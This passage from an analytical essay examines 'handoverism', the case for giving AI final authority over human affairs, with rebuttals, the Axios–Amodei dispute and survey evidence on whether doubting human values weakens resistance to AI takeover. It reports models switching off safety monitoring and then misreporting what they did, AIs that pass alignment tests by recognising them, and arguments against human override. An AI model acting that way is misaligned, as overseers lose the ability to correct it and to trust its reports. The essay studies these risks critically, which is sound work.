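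### Scott Alexander's five versions

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended handoverism in an October 2026 essay, *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes it from successionism because a handoverist puts human interests first but thinks that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve them best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

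He describes five versions, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names suggest very different amounts of power. A god has no limits, while a president usually has a constitution to obey and members of a parliament have to persuade one another. Political philosophers use "night-watchman state" for a government that only protects people from things like violence and theft. Kemal Atatürk founded the Turkish republic, whose army later removed elected governments that it thought had betrayed his principles.

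Alexander seems to like the last version best. In a passage that Teslo quotes, Alexander imagines that people have built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. He would then prefer to let the AI choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and suggests simply asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

This argument depends mostly on the condition that the AI is fully aligned. If "fully aligned" means that the AI wants what is good for people and knows how to bring it about, then people would do well under its rule by definition. The phrase "worthy successor" has the same weakness. A fully aligned AI might also decline to rule, because if people care about governing themselves, an AI that shared their values would care about human self-government too.

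Alexander also compares the state to a service provider. The comparison has some appeal, because most people are happy not to run the company that supplies their water, as long as the water is clean. But a dissatisfied customer can complain to a regulator, or sometimes switch to another company. Nobody could regulate a godlike AI or switch to an alternative. Many people also think of their country, unlike their water company, as something they belong to and help to run.

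Teslo had trouble finding a concrete account of how a handover would work. In her view, the most concrete one so far is the path in *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the most prominent people in AI safety.

### How much of the case depends on distrust

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a much longer argument for handing over power. The blogger argues that AI could make better decisions than people because it could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster. The blogger also thinks that humans will probably lose control of most important decisions in the long run whatever anybody does, so the real choice is which AIs will make them.

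Only the argument about virtue depends on a low opinion of humans. Every past society seems to have done terrible things, such as torturing prisoners or oppressing people for their race or religion, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to get morality right. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we already neglect wild animals and may go on to neglect digital minds, which could vastly outnumber us. The blogger describes AI systems as "already nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people" and would probably prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. This compares real politicians with today's chatbots, which nobody would put in charge of the world.

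The arguments about intelligence and speed would apply even if everyone were kind and honest. A surgeon might still let a machine operate if its patients survived more often, and a government might still be too slow to stop an attack that took a few seconds.

Intelligence alone doesn't justify giving AI the final say. If humans merely lacked knowledge, they could ask an AI for advice and decide for themselves. Bentham's Bulldog expects them to ignore the advice whenever it is unwelcome, just as many people conclude that eating meat is wrong but keep eating it. Distrust of human motives is therefore an important part of the case for letting AI rule rather than just advise.

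The blogger adds that letting humans overrule a much wiser AI would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. That would make Carlsen play worse, but everyone knows he is trying to win. If he might have taken a bribe to lose, a veto could be worth having, even if the beginner could recognize only the worst blunders.

Some people expect a handover without wanting one, and doubt about human values has little to do with their position. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that AI will replace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which he said that people in the industry share the intuition that this is inevitable, not the belief that it is good, and urged his audience to reject the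 consensus. The resigned employee whom Teslo met fits this description. He had come to accept a handover partly because he was so afraid that everyone might die, and he told her that rule by an AI was still much better than that.

### Consent and agency

Teslo thinks the happy version of a handover looks more like a dystopia. She can't see what democracy would mean if people no longer decided the world's direction, or how people would stay useful to one another if nobody needed their work. She has also said that earlier technology was meant to give people more agency, whereas some people in AI now openly aim to reduce it.

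Bentham's Bulldog offers several replies to the worry that handing power to AIs would disenfranchise humans. Voters already hand power to representatives, and hardly anyone objects to keeping children from voting. Most people care far more about the Earth than about distant galaxies, so humans could keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest. And if digital minds can be conscious, leaving all power with humans would disenfranchise those minds.

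The comparison with representatives leaves out elections, which let voters remove a bad representative. They might never be able to remove a superintelligence. The argument from digital minds is better, because a society that created conscious beings and gave them no say would be hard to defend. But if 10 billion humans shared the vote with a trillion AIs, humans would have about 1% of the votes, and whoever could copy an AI could copy its vote as well. People who want to keep control therefore have a reason not to create a trillion such minds.

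In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) rejects handing over power altogether: "I do not consent." He sees every person, group and AI as a coalition of competing wills. He argues that because nobody is perfectly aligned even with herself, an AI can't be perfectly aligned with her, let alone with humanity. He also thinks any permanent settlement would create permanent losers, who would be right to resist. He concludes that no single force deserves authority over everyone, and that a good future has to let people improve themselves instead of solving all their problems for them.

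Zhou believes that everybody who seeks power puts their own interests first, whatever they say, and he expects power-seeking men to be the ones who arrange a handover. He and Bentham's Bulldog both distrust humans, but Zhou wants to spread power out, while Bentham's Bulldog wants to give it to something better. Zhou's view has a practical advantage because it doesn't require anyone to identify what would be better.

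Even if he is right that perfect alignment is impossible, an AI might still be good enough. Parents have conflicting desires too, and most of them look after their children well. But "good enough" is a much riskier standard for a ruler nobody can remove than for a parent whose children will grow up and leave home.

Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies and too open to giving AI the future, and that humanists should take the lead instead. He considers support for handover mainstream within the movement, which has a lot of influence on AI safety research and on Anthropic in particular. These ties give outsiders a good reason to want somebody else to check the arguments for handover, though they don't show that the arguments are wrong.

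### What Axios reported and what Amodei denied

The argument became a public dispute between companies on November 25, 2026, when Axios published an article by Madison Mills. The headline of Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, was about AI leaders clashing over "surrendering human free will", but the article made more limited claims. People familiar with discussions inside Anthropic told Mills that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. She described the belief that humanity should surrender *some* decision-making power as a common view there, but gave no figures for how many employees held it.

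Mills also discussed public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told the New York Times in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

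Amodei answered the same day that he did not believe humans should surrender their free will to AI, and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He argued that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said the reporting had blurred the difference between letting an AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted limits on some tasks, including using AI to build more powerful AI without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its story.

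Amodei's denial was about his own beliefs, so he and Axios could both be right about what some of his employees think. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks. The distinction he drew fits most of them. An AI that decides when a car should brake isn't governing anyone. But the distinction is harder to apply when a task is also a large part of governing. In a 2024 essay, for example, he suggested as one possible future an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values.

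Two of his rivals had already spoken up for human control, though neither named Anthropic. On November 22, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He also said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future was a terrible sales pitch.

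All three companies compete for customers and staff, and Anthropic had sold its first shares to the public less than a week before the article appeared. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they used phrases such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing what they built. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the "top AI executives" in the Axios article were largely people repeating a line from OpenAI.

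A chief executive's praise for human control is therefore weak evidence of what his company will do, especially when many voters are angry about AI, though none of this shows that anybody was lying. Amodei's and Altman's stated positions are also very similar.

Mowshowitz and Connor Williams disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. The closest he found to a contrary statement was a 2023 Anthropic slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which he doubts the company ever fully approved. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's essays and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, said in a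 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff", but a colleague's expectations aren't good evidence of what Amodei wants.

### Whether opponents have a plan

Mowshowitz opposes a handover, but he doesn't think its other opponents have a workable alternative. As far as he can tell, every proposal for living with superintelligent AI either leads to something worse than a handover or would soon fall apart. The only alternative he knows of that avoids both problems is not building superintelligence. He says most AI companies understand that people don't want a handover, but the companies have nothing better to offer, so they talk about democracy and hope somebody will think of something.

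Mowshowitz discusses one serious attempt at an alternative. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Aligned AIs would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. The plan would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and Mowshowitz says he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

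On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Mowshowitz thought the post was excellent. But if the limits were low enough to keep people in control, they would amount to a version of his own exception, because companies would be agreeing not to build the most powerful systems they could.

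He argues that people who build a superintelligence will come under strong pressure to let it rule, and that this is a reason not to build it, though his argument is easy to mistake for a defence of handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, adds that "handover is not the plan" isn't itself a plan. He may be too quick to dismiss arrangements that nobody has worked out in detail, since people have only just started to think about them publicly. But anyone who opposes handover and still wants superintelligence should explain what would happen instead.

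An OpenAI employee who posts as roon described how people could lose control to AI without anyone planning it. He wrote that it is easy to oppose handing over control in principle, but that the organizations that have succeeded are those that give more of themselves over to AI. If he is right, a company could sincerely oppose the handover and still bring it about one decision at a time.

### How distrust lowers the standard of proof

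Wen, who supports handover, can still oppose takeover, and Bentham's Bulldog agrees that giving a misaligned AI control of the world would be extremely bad. But the worse Wen thinks humans are, the less sure she needs to be that the AI is safe before handing over power.

Suppose she values the future under an aligned AI at 100 and under a misaligned one at 0. If she values permanent human control at 60, she should hand over power only if she is more than 60% sure that the AI is aligned. If she values it at 10, she needs to be only more than 10% sure. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that, if there are objective moral truths for AIs to discover, a future without a handover would have less than 1% of the value of the best possible future. Taken literally, this estimate would justify handing over power to an AI with a 99% chance of being misaligned.

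The blogger doesn't recommend that. Before any handover, they want strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming. The AIs would also need stable preferences, an aptitude for philosophy and a record of good decisions in smaller jobs, such as running a company. But the blogger's rule against handing over power until people are sure about alignment has an exception for cases where "the alternative is worse", and someone who expects very little from humans will often think it is.

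A better answer is that Wen could hand over power later. If ten more years of research would raise the chance of an aligned AI from 50% to 90%, waiting would add 40 to the expected value of a handover. It would also mean ten more years of human rule, but that hardly matters in a future that might last millions of years. So even a person with a very low opinion of humanity should usually wait. She has a reason to hurry only if she thinks people will refuse to hand over power later, or will do something irreversible in the meantime.

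Bentham's Bulldog does have the first of these fears. The blogger argues that the case for handover should make people somewhat worried about short-term efforts to prevent one, because these make it less likely that a handover will ever happen. In particular, the blogger thinks it counts against making it harder for AI to make government decisions. The blogger is acting on a sincere belief about what would be best, so this is not complacency. It is also only one writer's view about policy. Still, a rule that keeps AI out of government would obstruct a misaligned AI as well as a good one, so weakening it would make a takeover easier.

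### Who would check the AI

Teslo asks how anyone could determine that an AI was benevolent. Testing helps only if bad AIs sometimes fail the tests. Suppose a company builds 100 AIs, of which 50 are aligned. All the aligned ones pass a test, and so do 10 of the others. An AI that passes then has a 50 in 60 chance of being aligned, or about 83%. If 8 of those 10 fail a second test that all the aligned ones pass, the chance rises to 50 in 52, or about 96%. But if those 10 passed because they could tell it was a test, they will probably pass the second one too, and the chance will stay at about 83% however many similar tests the company runs.

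As Davidson's readers pointed out, an AI that wanted power could also behave well until it had some. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that researchers will learn to read an AI's motives directly from its inner workings, and says that in 500 years we will surely either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead. Surviving for centuries beside an AI that could have killed us would be good evidence that it was friendly, but we would have had to take the risk that testing was supposed to rule out.

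Companies still can't always explain what their models do. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring while helping to repair its systems, and then gave accounts that didn't match what they had done. The company had no good explanation, according to Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026). The incidents may have been ordinary mistakes, but a company that can't tell whether its models were trying to avoid monitoring is far from knowing that one of them is fully aligned.

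Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people could keep a legal way to take power back, something like a constitutional convention. An aligned AI would presumably respect it, but a misaligned one would have no reason to, so the safeguard would be most likely to fail when people needed it.

Somebody would also have to decide that the AI had passed. Alexander writes of determining this to "our own satisfaction", but a company's engineers might be satisfied long before a farmer in Kenya was. The judges would be human, and if people are too selfish to govern well, they may also be too selfish to judge an AI honestly when they stand to gain from approving it. Anyone who distrusts human rulers should therefore be especially suspicious of a handover that a company or a president is eager to announce.

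Bentham's Bulldog proposes making it harder for anyone to choose an AI that favours them, either through an international project or through a rule that the leading companies' AIs must all agree on a plan while outside investigators check for collusion. The rule would catch an AI with values peculiar to one company, but it would be less useful against a flaw that all the AIs shared because their developers had trained them in similar ways.

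Huxiu, relaying a report by The Information, says that at a staff meeting in October Altman set out three options for who should control superintelligence: an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, a merger of the main AI companies, or a single company so far ahead that it could stop the others. He preferred the agency and rejected the single company, but said OpenAI couldn't risk giving up its competitive edge while everyone tried to agree.

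The journalist Garrison Lovely doubts that any of these companies can claim to be acting democratically. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), he objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that could replace us, and that people wouldn't vote for it if they had the chance. A worldwide referendum before any handover would partly answer him and Teslo. But voters would still have to rely on experts, many of them from the same companies, to tell them whether the AI was safe.

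## Is there evidence that doubt weakens resolve?

A low opinion of humans makes it easier to argue for handing power to AI, and it can weaken the case for preventing a takeover. But nobody seems to have published a study that directly tests whether it changes what people do. The nearest evidence comes from opinion polls, experiments about human extinction and a few personal stories.

### What a good test would look like

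Researchers could recruit 2,000 people who already give time or money to AI safety, and randomly assign half to read an essay like Barnett's and half to read something equally long on an unrelated subject. They would check that the essay had lowered readers' opinion of human values without changing how likely they thought a takeover was or whether anyone could prevent it. Six months later, the researchers would compare how much each group had given. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large difference would probably be due to the essay. To show complacency, the researchers would also have to ask how much each person now thought safety work was worth, because people like Leila may have good reasons to give less.

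Researchers who share the worry might not want to run this experiment, because it could reduce safety work. They could instead give participants an essay defending human values and see whether the participants then do more safety work.

A survey would be easier, but it could mislead. Suppose someone surveys 1,000 employees of AI companies and 1,000 employees of nonprofits that work on AI policy.

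| Employer | Doubters | Doubters who work on safety | Others | Others who work on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 400 | 40 (10%) | 600 | 60 (10%) |
| Nonprofits | 100 | 80 (80%) | 900 | 720 (80%) |
| Both | 500 | 120 (24%) | 1,500 | 780 (52%) |

In these invented figures, doubters are less than half as likely as other people to work on safety. Yet doubt makes no difference among people at AI companies, or among people who work elsewhere. The overall gap appears only because people at AI companies are more likely to be doubters and less likely to have safety jobs.

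Researchers could also survey people before and after they hear an argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes such a survey at Harvard, which included a question about the probability that AI will cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Researchers could do the same at a talk about human values, ideally with a second audience that hears a different talk. But people who go to such events are unusual. The Harvard audience put the probability at about 50% on average before the event, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16%.

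### When the future looks better, extinction looks worse

The most relevant experiments concern how bad people think human extinction would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first surveyed 183 Americans, 78% of whom called extinction bad. People who expected a better future tended to judge extinction worse. The correlation was 0.51, so expectations about the future accounted for about a quarter of the variation in those judgments. This fits the worry that doubt weakens resolve, because someone who thinks badly of human values will probably expect a worse future. But general optimism may explain part of the correlation, since self-described optimists also judged extinction worse.

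The researchers then gave 1,251 British participants a puzzle adapted from Derek Parfit, with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked those participants whether the gap was bigger between the first two outcomes or the last two. A person who chooses the second gap thinks extinction is uniquely bad, much worse than a catastrophe people could recover from. Different participants read different versions of the puzzle, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

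| Version of the puzzle | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| No further details | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The victims become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The most relevant comparison is between the last two rows. Promising people a utopia with no war, crime or sadness raised the figure by about 27 percentage points in both countries, compared with only reminding them to think about the long term. So the expected quality of the future does seem to affect how bad people think extinction would be.

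This doesn't yet show that doubt makes people care less about a takeover. No participant read about a bad future, so the experiment didn't test whether gloom has the opposite effect. Unlike the reminder, the utopia version also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which may account for some of the difference. Nothing survived in the extinction outcome, whereas a successionist expects AI to carry on. The participants were also solving a puzzle, which is much easier than giving up an evening or a salary.

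The experiments do suggest who might be most vulnerable to doubt. About three-quarters of the British participants who were given no further details thought the first gap was bigger, probably because they were thinking about the people who would die, so doubts about the far future may hardly affect them. Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who read the plain version and gave the usual ranking, 24 out of 28 found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers think this judgment may be an important motive for working on existential risk. If it is, doubt about the future could weaken resolve most among the people trying hardest to protect it.

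But the motive might also come from the work, since people who study existential risk are likely to come across Parfit's argument. It's unclear how much their answers depend on expecting a wonderful future. The utopia version raised the figure only from 86% to 95%, and with so few participants this could easily be chance.

### Beliefs can change while priorities stay the same

The last step of the worry is that people who think a takeover matters less will do less to prevent it. Two experiments in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) give some reason to doubt that people's priorities follow their beliefs so closely.

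In one experiment, the researchers asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a threat to a city of a million people, which made the size of the larger threat more obvious. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other group. But when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and things like healthcare and education, the two groups averaged 0.64 and 0.54 on a scale from −3 to 3, where higher numbers favour preventing extinction. Chance could explain that difference.

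In the other experiment, half of the 568 American participants took a short course on multiplying an event's probability by the harm it would do. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% among those who hadn't taken the course. By the method they had just learned, the lower estimate should have made extinction a lower priority, but they gave it about the same priority as the others did (−0.69 compared with −0.68).

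If priorities are this stable, an essay about the failings of humanity might not change them either. But neither experiment tried to change what people thought of human values, and each lasted only one session. The participants were also ordinary members of the public, and someone like Leila, who compares causes hour by hour, might respond much more strongly to a change in her beliefs.

Coleman and colleagues also asked people in the United States and China whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good or bad. Between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The question didn't specify a cause, so the answers don't show how many people would accept AI as a successor. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which some people want humanity gone so that AI can start fresh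 without human flaws. The scenario is imagined, so it isn't evidence of how common that motive is.

Fatalism doesn't seem widespread among the American participants. In one of the surveys, 92% said people could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. The researchers point out that some of these respondents might still think extinction is inevitable in the end, or that nobody knows which measures would work.

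### What the public and AI researchers say

Most Americans want people to stay in control of AI. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that more than half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) describes a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, which found that they don't want the utopias Silicon Valley has in mind. Connor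 Williams cites Teslo's article as evidence that handover is extremely unpopular with the public.

These results make it unlikely that many members of the public would welcome a takeover. They don't show whether the people who think worst of humanity are also the least concerned about AI, because that would require asking the same people about both.

One poll result looks different. In Rasmussen Reports' *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025), 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control the majority of public policy decisions, while 49% were opposed. That would be a kind of handover, and some of the 41% may well distrust humans. But they might distrust only politicians and have no doubts about human values. The pollsters also worked with the Heartland Institute, an advocacy group, so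 it would be worth seeing whether others get the same result with different wording.

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly covered what will happen and how fast development should go, not whether replacement by AI would be acceptable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 41% and 51% of them gave more than a 10% chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment. These estimates don't show whether a researcher would dread that outcome or welcome it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is evidence against the idea that most of them have stopped caring who ends up in charge,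 although people can want a slowdown for other reasons.

Researchers who aren't worried may not know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), based on a survey of 111 AI experts, reports that many had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Some of them saw AI as a tool that people can control, which is a reason not to worry about takeover even for someone who has no doubts about human values.

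Schubert and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people fail to act on climate change because they give less weight to the future, persuade themselves that the problem isn't serious, or feel that it is far away. Any of these reasons could also keep someone from working on AI safety, whatever they think of human nature.

### How often people argue for a successor

If doubt about human values were an important reason for not worrying about AI, people should mention it when they explain why they aren't worried. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to identify the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

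One group of arguments, about whether AI will protect humanity or replace it, contains 20 optimistic arguments and 16 pessimistic ones. The idea of a successor species appears mostly as a warning, in seven arguments that AI will make people obsolete. The most common optimistic argument is that AI will save people from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases.

Arguments that make replacement sound acceptable are rarer. Four optimistic arguments were that machines could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died, and three were that a future of people, machines or hybrids wasn't inherently threatening. One speaker thought extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a biological disaster, because the AI would probably go on to do something interesting. Another argument was that artificial beings could care more about the distant future than humans,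 who evolved to neglect it. Of these nine arguments, only the last depends mainly on a flaw in human values.

Koçak and colleagues also traced disagreements between optimists and pessimists back to the points where their reasoning first diverged. About 11% of these points were about what is good or bad, 40% were about what causes what, and 26% were about predictions. Six speakers discussed complacency, but they blamed it on people failing to feel the danger, never having seen a catastrophe of this kind, or denying what they found unsettling.

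Podcast guests aren't a random sample of the people who build AI, and they may keep unpopular opinions to themselves in front of a large audience. Sun heard successionist views in conversations and jokes, which a count like this would miss. The researchers acknowledge that what people say can differ from their private reasoning. The study is therefore better evidence that doubt plays a small part in public argument than that it plays a small part in people's decisions.

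### The 30 to 40% estimate

Support for handover might be much more common among people who work on AI safety. According to Williams, Teslo has estimated that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports it, and that the share is even higher inside AI companies.

This estimate is best treated as one observer's impression, since no published survey seems to have tested it. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay on handover, and the people a newcomer meets aren't a random sample. Even if she had picked 40 safety workers at random and 14 had supported handover, the true share could easily have been from 20% to 50%.

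Even an accurate figure wouldn't show that doubt had weakened anyone's resolve. Wen, for example, might work on alignment because she wants an AI that deserves power. Teslo writes that successionism doesn't seem popular or common, even in the circles where she keeps hearing about handover. A useful survey would cover safety workers' views on handover, successionism and takeover separately, and then how they spend their time.

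### Doubters who keep working

Several people with serious doubts about humans have worked to prevent a takeover. Christiano kept working on alignment, Carlsmith now works at Anthropic, and Davidson still calls AI takeover a disaster. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, who care mainly about preventing suffering, study how to keep AI from becoming malicious. Mowshowitz, who is pessimistic about plans for living with superintelligence rather than about human values, hasn't given up either and still opposes a handover.

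These examples show that doubt doesn't always make people give up, but they don't rule out that it has some effect. Suppose 100 safety researchers come to doubt human values, and 15 of them leave the field because of their doubt. A critic could still point to the 85 who stayed. The 15 who left would be harder to find because they would no longer be writing about AI safety. Doubt could also make some of the 85 work a little less, which outsiders wouldn't notice.

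The doubt in these examples is also fairly mild. Christiano and Carlsmith think human values are flawed, but neither accepts the parity claim. Barnett comes closer to accepting it, which is part of why he hesitates to push for more regulation. Similar doubts helped move one of his readers from AI safety towards animal welfare.

These two reports are probably the most direct evidence that doubt changes what people do, and they suggest that stronger doubt may have a larger effect. But they cover only two people, who both had other reasons too and may be wrong about why they changed their minds. Neither report is evidence of complacency, since both people may have been acting consistently with their beliefs.

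### Which came first

Even if a survey found that people who doubt human values do less to prevent an AI takeover, it would not show whether the doubt or the inaction came first. The resigned employee Teslo met had already given up on humans staying in control. Suppose he later reads an essay on human cruelty and finds it comforting to agree. A survey the following year would count him as someone who thinks poorly of humanity and does nothing to prevent a takeover, and it would look as if his doubt had caused his inaction.

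Elon Musk may be a real example of part of this sequence, moving from resisting replacement to accepting it. Teslo points out that he first became interested in AI as a way to fight Larry Page's successionism, and thinks he now seems to have accepted the possibility of succession. But judging by his bootloader posts, he may have done so without doubting human values.

The correlation Schubert and colleagues found could also reflect cause and effect in either direction. People may care less about extinction because they expect a poor future, or people who don't much care about extinction may find it easy to be gloomy about the future.

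Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people twice. They might ask 1,000 safety workers what they think of human values, how hopeful they are about preventing a takeover, and how many hours they work on it, then repeat the questions a year later. Among people who start with the same hopes and hours, if those with a much lower opinion of humans usually work less than the others a year later, that would support the worry. If people who lose hope during the first year usually come to think worse of humans afterwards, the doubt is at least partly a result of giving up. Both could happen, and a third survey would help to separate them.

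A cheaper study could start with existing posts. Many people in this debate have written about AI under their own names for ten years or more, and the dates of those posts would show whether each of them lost hope before losing respect for humanity.

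## Is accepting replacement a rationalization?

Critics of successionism often suspect that its supporters accepted replacement first and looked for arguments afterward. If the critics are right, doubt about human values may be an excuse for complacency rather than its cause.

### How people come to believe what suits them

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished two kinds of motive that affect how people think. When people want an accurate answer, they usually think harder, but when they want a particular answer, they search their memories for facts and rules that support it. A student who wants to believe she will do well may remember her good marks more easily than her bad ones, and invent a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that she could have made a case for the opposite conclusion.

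Kunda thought motivated reasoning had limits because people like to feel objective. They adopt the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification they think would persuade a neutral observer, and strong arguments can still lead them to accept conclusions they dislike. If she is right, an engineer who wants to believe that replacement by AI would be fine needs respectable reasons, and he can find plenty in the writings of Moravec, Sutton and Shiller.

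Kunda also described a rival explanation, which critics of this research had pressed in the 1970s. People may reach convenient conclusions because the conclusions fit what they already believed, rather than because they want them to be true. An engineer who has seen technology improve his life may honestly expect AI to do the same. An observer would have trouble telling him from a colleague who believes it because he wants to.

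Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their thoughts conflict or when they act against their beliefs. They can relieve it by changing a belief. In a 1983 experiment, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper recruited 30 people who opposed banning alcohol on campus. Ten wrote an essay in favour of the ban after the researchers stressed that they could refuse. Another ten wrote in favour because the researchers told them to, and the last ten wrote against the ban. Those who had felt free to refuse changed their opinions most, in theory because they couldn't blame anyone else for what they had written. The reported effect was 2.4 standard deviations, compared with about 0.3 or 0.4 for a typical effect in social psychology.

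Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) did not reproduce the main result when they ran a similar experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*). They found no significant difference in attitude between people who felt free to refuse and people who had received instructions. But both groups moved towards the view they had argued for, compared with people who wrote about something neutral.

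Critics replied that even the instructed people felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), some of the replicators answered that earlier studies had reported the effect even when the instructed group felt at least as free. They agreed that their result didn't disprove dissonance theory, but said it cast doubt on one of the theory's most popular experiments. Most earlier versions of the experiment had fewer than 30 people per group. So a person who spends years explaining why AI is good may well come to believe it, but psychologists are less sure why than their textbooks suggest.

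In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster described a third process, in which people stop wanting something because they think they can't have it, without noticing why their wishes have changed. He contrasted this with deliberately learning to be content with what is possible. The title comes from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. One way to tell whether someone's wishes have changed like this is to make what they gave up available. If the fox wants the grapes again once it has a ladder, it had given them up only because they were out of reach.

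### Kulveit's account of how the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit's 2025 post *The Memetics of AI Successionism* applies ideas like these to people who work on AI. He considers successionism false and dangerous, but the post is mostly about why it might spread whether or not it is true. He begins with five sources of tension:

1. Most people who build AI have heard that it could end in catastrophe, but they want to think of themselves as good.
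2. Even without a catastrophe, AI might make human skills and achievements seem unimportant, which is a sad prospect.
3. Extinction is so dreadful that people would rather not think about it.
4. People like to be on the winning side of history.
5. Technology has generally made life better for centuries, so it is hard to believe that this technology might not.

The most comforting story would be one in which the builders are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. People can build such a story by combining ideas they have already heard and repeating the combinations that relieve the tension. Kulveit lists four groups of ideas they could use.

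| Idea already in circulation | How it could relieve the tension |
|---|---|
| Humans are cruel and irrational | Losing them would matter less |
| AIs deserve moral concern, or are our children | Making way for them would be fair |
| Nobody can stop progress | Obsolescence is destiny, not defeat |
| The strong should replace the weak | Building powerful machines is admirable |

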